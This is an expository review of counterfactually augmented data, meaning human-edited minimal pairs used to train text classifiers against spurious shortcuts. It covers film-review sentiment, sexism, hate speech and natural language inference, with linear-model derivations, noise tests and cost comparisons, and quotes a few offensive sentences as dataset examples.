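# Human-edited minimal pairs as training data against shortcuts in value judgments

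## Shortcuts, minimal pairs and how people write them

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for systems that judge text. Researchers start with labeled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and ask people to change each one just enough that a different label applies. They then train a model on the originals and the edited versions together, hoping it learns which properties of a text should affect its judgment and which should not. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) developed the procedure for film reviews and for logical relations between sentences. Other groups soon applied it to sexism and hate speech, where a wrong judgment can silence a harmless user or leave abuse online.

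### How a classifier picks up a shortcut

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. People label thousands of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The simplest kind, a linear model over single words, gives each word a weight and labels a review positive if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. "Excellent" gets a high weight because it appears mostly in favourable reviews. BERT, a larger model, is a neural network trained on a large amount of text before researchers adapt it to one task. Models like it combine words in much more complicated ways, but they also learn from whatever correlates with the label.

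This procedure does not distinguish a good reason for a label from a coincidence. When Kaushik and colleagues trained linear models on reviews from the film site IMDb, the models learned to treat "horror" as one of the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Both words describe a film's genre, and a horror film can be excellent. Genre is a spurious feature here, because it correlates with the label in the training data but should not affect the judgment. Praise and complaint are relevant features, which should affect it. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious feature.

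The size of the resulting error follows from the data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, assume that the spurious feature S and the relevant content of a text vary independently once the label Y is fixed. A model that has learned the training data's probabilities exactly then starts from the log-odds that the relevant content warrants and adds a term that depends only on the spurious feature:

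λ(s) = log [ P(S = s | Y = positive) / P(S = s | Y = negative) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "horror" appears in 10% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. The term is then log 0.5, so the presence of the word halves the odds of a positive verdict. This penalty makes the model more accurate as long as the proportions hold, but harms its predictions once they change.

However, a spurious feature in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found a word pattern that was associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 10 in a large set of sentence pairs, but neither of the two models they tested depended on it.

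Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because the test data come from the same source as the training data. Researchers usually set aside a random part of the labelled texts and measure accuracy on that. Horror reviews lean negative in this in-domain data too, so the shortcut still produces correct answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the stars from the moons in the original pictures, so testing on more pictures of that kind can't show which rule the network follows. Finding out requires out-of-domain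 data, which come from another source, or data that someone has altered on purpose.

Average accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on shortcuts. The BERT model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, classified 92.6% of test comments correctly. But when they divided the comments into sixteen groups, by label and by which of eight identities a comment mentions, accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. Of the ten suspicious patterns their method found in the training comments, six contained identity words. BERT's predictions shifted when a language model rewrote comments to remove the patterns, which is fairly direct evidence that BERT had been using them. Larger models still use shortcuts. Matton and colleagues point to language models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or choose differently when someone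 reorders the options.

### Minimal pairs and the two kinds of edit

Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in a single sound and mean different things, like "pat" and "bat". For classifiers, a minimal pair is two texts that differ by the smallest edit needed to change or test one thing. The edit can be label-changing, which makes the opposite judgment correct, or label-preserving, which leaves the original judgment correct. For example, swapping the names and pronouns in a short biography preserves the label if the label is the person's occupation. CAD consists of original texts and versions of them with label-changing edits.

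*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) includes a pair from a sexism dataset in which "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". The edit changes only the subject of the sentence, so the prohibition, the mention of sport and the blunt tone each occur once under "sexist" and once under "not sexist".

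Their hate speech pair changes "Lets talk about the antithesis of hard work: immigrants" so that it ends in "my brother". The new sentence is still an insult, but it no longer counts as hate because Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), who built the dataset, define hate in *Learning from the Worst* as abuse that targets group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. On a forum that bans all insults, the same edit would be label-preserving because both sentences would break the rules. Whether an edit changes the label therefore depends on the rule behind the label and can't be determined from the words alone, and people disagree about the rule for value judgments.

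### How Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected their pairs

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 jobs with an approval rate above 97%. To keep the work manageable, they dropped the longest fifth of the reviews in the training half of the IMDb collection. They drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers received each review, with instructions to edit it so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

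The method's promise depends mostly on the third instruction. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) stress in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that an editor who turns a scathing review of a horror film into a rave has no reason to change the word "horror", so the word now appears in a positive review.

Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected roughly 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. They approved no revision for 60 reviews and kept one revision, picked at random, for each of the others. This gave 1,707 training pairs, 245 validation pairs and 488 test pairs. The low rejection rate shows that paid workers can reverse a review's sentiment, but it is weak evidence that they changed only what was necessary, because needless changes were not grounds for rejection. The edits also left detectable traces, since a BERT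 model trained to tell revised reviews from originals was correct 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Workers rewrote one of the two sentences, keeping the other fixed, so that a different label applied. They did this once for each of the two other labels. For this task, a separate set of workers checked the results, with three checking each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

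The two tasks involved 713 people, and edits by 518 of them are in the final datasets. In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes and revising a sentence about four. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, or $7.80 an hour at five minutes a review, and $0.15 per check. The whole study cost $10,778.14. Edits cost more than labels. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), whose *Call me sexist, but* is the source of the sexism pairs, paid 20 cents for an edit and 6 cents for a label.

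Kaushik and colleagues sorted the common ways of turning a film review around into eight kinds.

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting fact as hoped for | is fantastic | is supposed to be fantastic |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | the same adjectives in scare quotes, plus "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting modifiers | Atlantis' landscape | Atlantis' predictable landscape |
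| Replacing modifiers | highly fascinating | highly expected |
| Inserting phrases | hardly any action | hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes) |
| Diminishing via qualifiers | more and more intriguing | only slightly more intriguing |
| Differing perspectives | not all of the story makes full sense | some of the story makes sense |
| Changing ratings | 3 stars out of 10 | 8 stars out of 10 |

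A model can learn different things from each kind of edit. Replacing a modifier contrasts a word of praise with a word of blame. The sarcastic edit leaves "deep" and "realistic" in a review that is now negative, so a model has to use the context to classify it correctly. Changing the rating alters a number, which is useful for little besides reviews that end in a score.

### Two editors, two edits

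Two workers edited each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could measure how closely their edits matched. They marked the positions where each worker had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number of positions both had changed by the number at least one had changed (the Jaccard similarity). The result was 25.5% overall, which means that two workers who each changed ten positions would have about four in common. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and fell steadily with length, to 16.2% for the longest.

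Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measure, which counts no agreement when two editors reverse the same sentence by changing neighbouring words. Some may come from editors who changed more than they had to. But a longer review contains more opinions and more places to reverse each one, so we would expect agreement to fall with length if editors have a choice of edits. Even a single sentence can offer a choice. Samory and colleagues give the example "women are usually not as smart as men". An editor can reverse the comparison by deleting "not", or keep the comparison and replace the trait by changing "smart" to "tall". Both edits are tiny, and both remove the sexism.

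So a text has no single minimal edit, because the instruction to change little limits how much an editor alters but not which relevant feature the editor picks. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, warn that workers may fall back on simple patterns, in which case their edits change only a few of the relevant features. Kaushik and colleagues also kept only one revision per review, which discarded some of the variety they had paid for.

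Vidgen and colleagues gave their trained annotators four guidelines for choosing an edit: write something realistic; firmly meet the criteria of the new label; vary the type of hate, the target and the manner of editing as much as possible; and, last, make as few changes as the other three allow. The annotators swapped the target ("black people" for "the local council"), reversed the sentiment, negated the attack, or quoted hateful words to comment on them. A colleague checked each edit, but 18 of the roughly 15,000 edits still failed to change the label.

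### What minimal pairs are not

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of edit for testing. A contrast set is a small group of variants of one test item, most of which have a different correct label, and a model passes only if it gets the item and all its variants right. Gardner and colleagues want experts, ideally the dataset's creators, to write the variants, and they keep the variants out of training. For film sentiment, three annotators re-edited 588 of the reviews that Kaushik's crowd workers had edited, which took about 70 hours, or some seven minutes each. In one, a viewer who had been "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused". BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test reviews to 84.2% on the experts' versions, while people scored about 94% on both. Failing a contrast set reveals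 a fault in the model, but passing is only weak evidence that it has none, since the set contains only a few of the possible variants. Sen and colleagues treat CAD and contrast sets as one concept with two theoretical backgrounds, which seems right for the edits themselves, though in practice the two differ in whether a model trains on them.

Highlighted rationales are passages that an annotator marks as the reason for a label. They are easier to collect than edits, but they don't provide a second text in which "horror" appears with the opposite label.

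The term "adversarial example" usually means an input that someone has altered to change a model's answer without changing the correct label. Gardner and colleagues call this almost the methodological opposite of a contrast set. But usage is loose, and Samory and colleagues call their own label-changing edits adversarial.

Automatic word swaps replace words by rule, such as "he" with "she", a word with its synonym, or one name with another. They take very little effort and are mostly used for edits meant to preserve the label. Whether they do depends on the task. Swapping the pronoun in a sentence about a doctor who is late changes nothing that matters, but in the sexism data 79% of the label-changing edits involve a gender word. Rules that reliably reverse a label are much harder to write because they mostly require a program that can already make the judgment, as Gardner and colleagues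 observe. Language models now write label-reversing edits too.

Developers also train language models on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). These pairs are rarely minimal, because separately written answers tend to differ in length, layout, tone and content at once.

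## Why a label-changing pair can cancel a shortcut

Training rewards a model for using whatever predicts the label, so it cannot learn to ignore the word "horror" from the original film reviews alone. Adding edited reviews can teach it to do so, but how well this works depends on what the editor changed. A small linear model shows exactly how.

### Correlation and cause

Statistical learning replaces the question "what makes a review positive?" with "which reviews are people likely to label positive?" As Kaushik and colleagues point out, a relevant feature is then just one that predicts the label. Standard methods have no further test that would count "dull" as relevant but exclude "horror" when both predict the label. More reviews from the same site don't help, because they only make the estimates of the same correlations more precise.

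Intervening on something means changing it without changing anything that does not depend on it. A correlation is causal if intervening on one side changes the other, and spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause. For example, cheap production might lead to both more horror and more bad acting. Changing the genre word in a review that complains about the acting would leave the review negative, so the correlation between genre and sentiment is spurious.

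In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined "spurious" causally. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a person would not use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. The tides and the brightness of the night sky reliably predict each other because both follow the moon, but neither causes the other. A classifier for hateful comments could rely on an identity word that predicts the label on every forum anyone tests and still treat the people that word names unfairly.

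The causal definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can go back and intervene on a training set that has already been collected. Correlations are a poor substitute for intervention. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can correlate with a label that does not depend on it, and that a label can depend on a feature without correlating with it. For example, "not" could show no correlation with the label if it turned praise into complaint as often as complaint into praise. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the domain has to say which correlations are dangerous. Ravuru and Srivastava account for this limit when they search for shortcuts. They first check whether a model overpredicts a label on texts that contain a suspicious cue but for which that label is wrong, and they use the result only to decide which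 cues to test by editing.

Some features affect the label but don't determine it on their own. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features, which researchers often also call spurious, are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones. For example, deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses the verdict, but a model that treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review will get "not bad" wrong.

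An editor who rewrites a review carries out the intervention that the snapshot lacks. But the editor must already know which label is correct after the change. We can use causal language to work out what to ask a person about a text, but the person still has to supply the answer.

### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Kaushik and colleagues (2020) describe two ways to think about an edit and work through a linear model of each. On the causal reading, the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a comment and marks it as hateful. On the anticausal reading, the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review.

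For the causal reading, let a common cause Z feed into a relevant feature R and a spurious feature S, and let only R affect the label Y:

R = Z + noise, S = Z + noise, Y = R + noise

Z and each noise term have variance 1. Least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, then gives R a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0, so there is no shortcut even though S correlates with the label. But if the model receives only a blurred copy of R, with extra noise of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because S now carries information about R that the blurred copy has lost. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data is in a similar position because it represents the text imperfectly. For instance, genre would help a network that misses sarcasm predict the label.

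In the anticausal reading, Z influences both the reviewer's opinion Y and some other attribute, such as the film's genre. The opinion produces R and the other attribute produces S. With the same unit values, the weights on R and S are 0.625 and 0.125, even without blurring. R is only an imperfect sign of the opinion, so S always adds information about it.

On the causal reading, the editor intervenes on R, so that each text has one version that the label fits and one that it doesn't. On the anticausal reading, the researchers intervene on the label, and the editor simulates the result by writing the review that would have existed if the opinion had been the opposite and everything else the same. Either way, the label no longer depends on Z, so S carries no information about the label and the weight on S falls to zero. The editor's job looks harder on the anticausal reading, because someone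 who loved the film might have discussed other scenes, and an editor told to change little will not add them.

Whether the causal or anticausal reading fits depends on how the data were produced. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) decide this by asking whether the text or the label existed first. They class review sentiment as anticausal and labels that outsiders assign to someone else's text as causal, which would cover most hate speech data. By their test, the edited half of any CAD set is anticausal, because the editor receives the target label before writing.

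Even reviews are probably a mixture of two processes. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) scored the sentiment of each sentence in 34,851 Yelp reviews of local businesses. If the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the reviewer had weighed things up in writing and then chosen a rating. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they inferred that the feeling came first. By this rule, the weighing came first in 56% of the Yelp reviews and 39% of app reviews. They had no record of how anybody wrote a review, so these shares depend on the psychological rule being right. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) adds a third process, in which an annotator reads the review and guesses the writer's rating.

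### The cancellation in a linear model

Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* uses a simplified version of the anticausal reading. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simplest case there is one relevant feature, R, and one spurious feature, S, and each equals the label plus its own independent noise of variance 1. R and S therefore both average 1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones. The link between R and the label holds in all data, but S's link to the label may change in new data.

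The training data doesn't show this difference. Swapping the two columns of numbers would leave the data exactly the same, so a method that uses only the data has no basis for selecting R.

Least squares finds the weights by solving two equations:

Cov(R,R) · w_R + Cov(R,S) · w_S = Cov(R,Y)

Cov(S,R) · w_R + Cov(S,S) · w_S = Cov(S,Y)

All the variables have mean zero, so each covariance is the average of the product of two variables. Cov(R,R) and Cov(S,S) are both 2, with 1 from the label and 1 from the noise. Cov(R,S) is 1 because the two features share only the label. Cov(R,Y) and Cov(S,Y) are also 1. The equations become 2w_R + w_S = 1 and w_R + 2w_S = 1, so both weights are 1/3. Joshi and He assume unlimited data, so this shortcut is not caused by a small sample.

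Now an editor rewrites every text. The edit moves R by two units towards the opposite class, so a review with R around 1 ends up around −1. The label flips but S doesn't change, so in the edited texts R still agrees with the label and S now disagrees with it.

| Covariance | Originals | Edited texts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| R with itself | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S with itself | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R with S | 1 | −1 | 0 |
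| R with the label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S with the label | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The equations are now 2w_R = 1 and 2w_S = 0, so w_R = 1/2 and w_S = 0. This works even if the editor doesn't know that S exists, as long as the edit leaves S unchanged.

The edited texts also contain the shortcut, but in reverse, so a model trained on them alone would get weights of 1/3 and −1/3. Such a model should do badly on originals, and a model trained on originals should do no better than guessing on edited texts, because the two features would have equal and opposite effects on the prediction. Kaushik and colleagues found something close to this when they trained linear classifiers on film reviews. Training on originals gave 80.0% accuracy on originals and 51.0% on edited reviews, while training on edited reviews gave 91.2% on edited reviews and 58.3% on originals. When they trained on both sets together, "horror",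 "romantic" and odd predictors like "script" and "my" stopped predicting sentiment. BERT trained on originals lost much less accuracy on edited reviews, falling from 87.4% to 82.2%, so the linear account describes simple classifiers better than pretrained ones.

In the linear model, cancelling the shortcut lowers accuracy on data like the originals from 92% to 84%, because S helped there. Accuracy rises from 76% to 84% where S is unrelated to the label, and from 50% to 84% where S's correlation with the label is reversed.

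The cancellation also requires about as many edited texts as originals. Kaushik and colleagues added their 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, so only 8% of the mixture was edited. With that mixture, the linear model would have weights of about 0.39 and 0.25, so it would keep most of the shortcut. Their linear classifier scored 76.2% on edited reviews after this training, compared with 87.3% after training on 1,707 originals and 1,707 edited reviews.

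### What the derivation takes for granted

This model assumes that the editor changes every relevant feature and nothing else, and that the new label is correct for the edited text. Real editors don't fully meet any of these conditions, and the same equations show how much that matters.

Suppose the editor flips S along with R in half of the edited texts, for example by turning a horror film into a romance while turning a complaint into praise. The weights are then about 0.47 and 0.13, so the shortcut shrinks but does not disappear. An editor who always flipped both would reproduce the original data and leave the shortcut unchanged.

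Worse, editors can add or strengthen cues themselves. Joshi and He found that in the inference data of Kaushik and colleagues, the edits made negation words an even stronger sign of contradiction. On a test set built to defeat that cue, a model trained on the pairs scored 49.6%, against 57.5% for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. BERT may have used such cues to tell edited film reviews from originals, although it may partly have recognised typical ways of reversing an opinion. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that edits can introduce new spurious correlations, and that it is hard to say what robustness the pairs guarantee if annotators choose the edits by intuition. Edits by language models have the same problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes how rewriting an answer to change one quality can accidentally change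 others, and adds pairs labelled as ties to compensate.

The requirement to change all the relevant features is easier to overlook. A relevant feature that no editor touches appears equally often under both labels, just as S does, so the model learns to ignore it too. Joshi and He test for this by training on one type of edit and testing on others. In a related experiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained models on what remained, which should fit either label. Three of their simpler models still classified 58% to 60% of complete test reviews correctly, while BERT did no better than chance. The remaining text therefore contains some signal, but the experiment can't show whether it comes from coincidences such as genre or from opinions the editors missed.

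Wrong labels do the least damage, at least if they are random. Kaushik and colleagues rejected roughly 2% of film review edits. If that share of edits failed to change the correct label, the weights would be 0.49 and just below zero. At 20%, they would be about 0.40 and −0.04. This is reassuring for film reviews, but the errors may not be random for value judgments, since annotators who share a narrow view of what counts as sexist will consistently mislabel the same kinds of edit.

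### The noise test

In the linear models of Kaushik and colleagues, adding noise to the relevant feature shifts weight to the spurious one, and under the anticausal interpretation, adding noise to the spurious feature shifts weight back. This let them test whether the passages that editors change behave like relevant features. If so, scrambling those passages in the training data should hurt performance most on data from other sources, while scrambling the rest should do comparatively little harm there, or even help.

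They substituted random vocabulary words for a growing share of the words that editors had changed in the 1,707 original reviews. Separately, they did the same to the words that editors had left alone. They trained on the damaged reviews, repeated each run five times, and tested on intact film reviews and on Yelp reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent with none and with all of the words in each group replaced.

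| Model and test data | No noise | Edited words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Linear classifier, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The linear classifier's results fit the prediction well. Without the edited words, its accuracy on Yelp fell by about 28 points, to roughly chance. Without the other words, which make up most of a review, its accuracy fell by ten points on film reviews and rose by 1.5 on Yelp. The unedited text seems to have helped the classifier on film reviews and slightly reduced its accuracy on restaurant reviews.

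BERT's results are less consistent. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words raised its Yelp accuracy to 85.4%, but replacing all of them cut it by 13.6 points. BERT may have needed opinions contained in the unedited text, or a pretrained model may learn poorly from reviews that are mostly gibberish. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Kaushik and colleagues also let software choose the words, using those with the highest attention weights in a neural network. The linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% when those words were replaced and to 74.4% when the others were replaced, so the contrast disappeared. Human editors evidently identify something that this method misses. For natural language inference, scrambling the words that people had marked as reasons lowered BERT's accuracy on other test sets by 21 to 32 points, while scrambling the remaining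 words lowered it by 2 to 6 points. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only sentence pairs with at least ten marked words, and in many of those pairs the marked words far outnumbered the rest.

The test is good evidence that editors change words whose connection to sentiment carries over from films to restaurants. It is weak evidence for the causal account, since anyone would expect a sentiment classifier to fail after losing words like "excellent" and "awful". Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text differs from a few Gaussian variables. They also note that a spurious feature can still predict the label in a new domain, as genre might for both books and audiobooks, in which case ignoring it would bring no gain. Every model in the noise test was trained only on original reviews, so the results cannot show that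 training on pairs removes a shortcut.

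## Do pairs beat the same amount of ordinary data?

Papers on CAD often don't separate three claims. The first two are that training on pairs makes a model more accurate on edited texts and on texts from a new source. The third and most demanding is that pairs improve accuracy more than an equal number of ordinary examples, or more than as many ordinary examples as the same money would buy. Almost any extra data helps a model that has seen only 1,700 examples, so a study without one of these comparisons can't show whether the editing mattered.

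### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues saw the largest effects in a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions and, unlike BERT, is not pretrained. The table gives accuracy in percent on 488 original test reviews and on the revised version of each.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
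| 1,700 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

After training on originals alone, the Bi-LSTM scored close to chance on revised reviews. After training on both versions, it scored 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.5% on originals (the paper's introduction gives 81.7%). Training on more originals instead helped much less, giving 59.6% on revised reviews with 3,400 originals and 68.0% with 19,000. BERT had much less room to improve, but it still did better on revised reviews after training on 3,400 mixed reviews than after training on 19,000 originals.

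On original reviews, BERT scored 1.7 points lower when trained on the mixture than when trained on 3,400 originals. That difference is about eight reviews out of 488 and could be chance. The Bi-LSTM did slightly better with the mixture.

Pairs clearly beat ordinary data on edited film reviews. But the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, revised the reviews in both the training and test sets. Some of the gain may come from the model learning how these workers reverse a review's sentiment.

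### Tweets, products and restaurants

Unedited texts make a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested the models trained on 3,400 film reviews on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, training on the mixture beat training on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

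Those test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. If most reviews in a test are positive, a model that leans towards "positive" gains accuracy without getting better at judging reviews. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison on balanced test sets in their 2020 follow-up. The table shows how many points the mixture gained over an equal number of originals each time. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier based on word counts, and the 2020 Bi-LSTM had an added attention mechanism.

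| Model | Amazon, 2019 | Amazon, 2020 | Tweets, 2019 | Tweets, 2020 | Yelp, 2019 | Yelp, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 15.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 16.8 | 2.5 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Every gain is still positive, but most of the very large ones have disappeared. The change in the Bi-LSTM could explain why its gains shrank, but not why those of naive Bayes did too, so the label proportions in the first tests probably inflated the results. A typical gain of two to five points on reviews, and more on tweets, is a better estimate. These newer results are also the best evidence that human-written pairs can beat the same amount of ordinary data on new sources.

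### Inference

The result was different for natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues took their sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection of short scene descriptions paired with hypotheses written by crowd workers. They trained BERT on 8,300 examples, about 1,700 originals and the rest edits, and compared it with BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Training on the full SNLI training set of 500,000 examples gave only 64.3% on the edited pairs.

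The edits also weakened a known shortcut. The wording of an SNLI hypothesis often reveals the label, for instance by containing "not", so a model can do well without using the premise. A Bi-LSTM given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary examples and 44.0% after training on the mixture. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%. The shortcut weakened because when an editor rewrites the premise and keeps the hypothesis, the same hypothesis appears under several labels.

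Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested inference models on data from another source, which Kaushik and colleagues had not done. They trained RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained for longer and on more data, on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited examples, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals that the editors had started from. They drew five different samples for the ordinary set and ran every training set 20 times with varying settings. They then tested the models on MNLI, an inference collection whose premises come from ten kinds of text instead of scene descriptions.

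Huang and colleagues found that training on a mixture of original and edited examples gave better results on MNLI than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary examples. If they had compared the mixture only with the 1,700 originals, they would have reported a success.

Huang and colleagues also tried sets of deliberately difficult examples, and on most of these the mixture and the ordinary data again performed about equally. The exception was a set in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true". These words contain a negation but don't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. On this set the mixture did worse than the ordinary data and worse than the 1,700 originals alone, so adding the 6,600 edits hurt performance. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had made negation a stronger cue, which Joshi and He later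 found in the same data.

To explain why the pairs did no better on MNLI than ordinary data, Huang and colleagues counted distinct four-word sequences. The 1,700 originals contain 21,500, the originals mixed with their edited versions contain 42,500, and an ordinary set as large as the mixture contains 60,200. The mixture has only about 70% of the ordinary set's variety because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. Its improvement over the originals alone might therefore come from the new wording and not from the contrast between versions. This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation, since no experiment held the wording constant. The edits may also have changed too few of the relevant features.

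Taken together, the inference results show that a model can rely less on one shortcut and still gain nothing on new text.

### What an edit costs

Comparing equal numbers of examples is right only if edits and new examples cost the same. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) included cost in its experiment, which used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Crowd workers flipped the answer to each question by adding or removing at most four terms. They kept editing until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had little confidence in the right answer, and other workers then checked the results. This expanded about 4,000 questions into 17,323, in clusters of an original and its variants.

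Let a new question cost 1 and an edited one cost r. With C clusters of c questions each, the total budget is

b = (1 + (c − 1) · r) · C

A budget of 1,500 buys 1,500 questions through ordinary collection. If edits cost the same as new questions (r = 1), it also buys 1,500 questions in clusters of four, but from only 375 originals. The same budget buys about 2,140 questions in clusters at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

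Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on samples of this kind. When an edit cost as much as a new question, clusters did about as well as single questions on two of three test sets. When an edit cost 60% as much (r = 0.6), clusters did better by 9% on edited questions written by experts and by 4.5% on MultiRC, a question set from another source. The advantage therefore came from the lower price of edits, since one edit improved the model about as much as one new question.

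Their comparison of the complete training sets, which are similar in size, gave more mixed results. RoBERTa scored 76.5% on MultiRC when trained on the clusters and 70.3% when trained on the original BoolQ, although the difference is only about 16 answers out of 260. On BoolQ's own questions, the cluster-trained model did worse (78.6% against 86.1%). It did almost ten points better on the crowd workers' edits (78.4% against 68.7%) but slightly worse on the experts' edits (69.3% against 71.1%). Part of the gain on the workers' edits comes from the design, because the workers had chosen edits that confused a BoolQ-trained model. But the lack of a similar gain on the experts' edits also supports the worry about film reviews, that a model may learn how one group of people edits.

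Researchers disagree about whether edits are cheap. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They did not know what a BoolQ question had cost and guessed $0.60, which gives r = 1/3. Huang and colleagues assumed instead that editing an example takes about as long as writing one, and concluded that crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data. They cite *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) for this assumption. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues collected five inference datasets of 8,500 examples each, using different instructions, some of which had annotators edit prefilled text. None of the new instructions beat ordinary writing when the researchers used the data to prepare models for other tasks, though all of them produced fewer giveaway patterns.

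Both sides compare an edit with an example that somebody has to write, but for many judgments the texts already exist. IMDb reviewers supply star ratings with their reviews, so an ordinary labelled review is nearly free, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had to pay for every revision. Their tests on other sources used only training sets of 3,400 reviews, so the results do not show whether pairs would beat 19,000 ordinary reviews there. At the prices that Samory and colleagues paid for the sexism data, r is more than 3, so the cost of one labelled message and its edited version would have bought labels for four messages. An argument for pairs in value judgments therefore can't rest on low cost, although this comparison somewhat overstates the case against editing, since most messages picked at random are not sexist and an edit guarantees an example of the rarer kind.

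### Why sentiment gained and inference did not

The control group accounts for part of the disagreement, but Kaushik and colleagues also matched the number of examples and still found gains for sentiment. The difference in task is the more likely reason. The noise test suggested that the words editors change in film reviews also signal sentiment in restaurant reviews. Inference has no similarly small set of words that signal the label. In one edit, the premise describes a man with glasses, and the worker changed the hypothesis from "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears bifocals", which changed the label from contradiction to neutral. A model can learn from this that glasses need not be bifocals, but that helps little with other sentence pairs, and a new ordinary example would have added a new scene.

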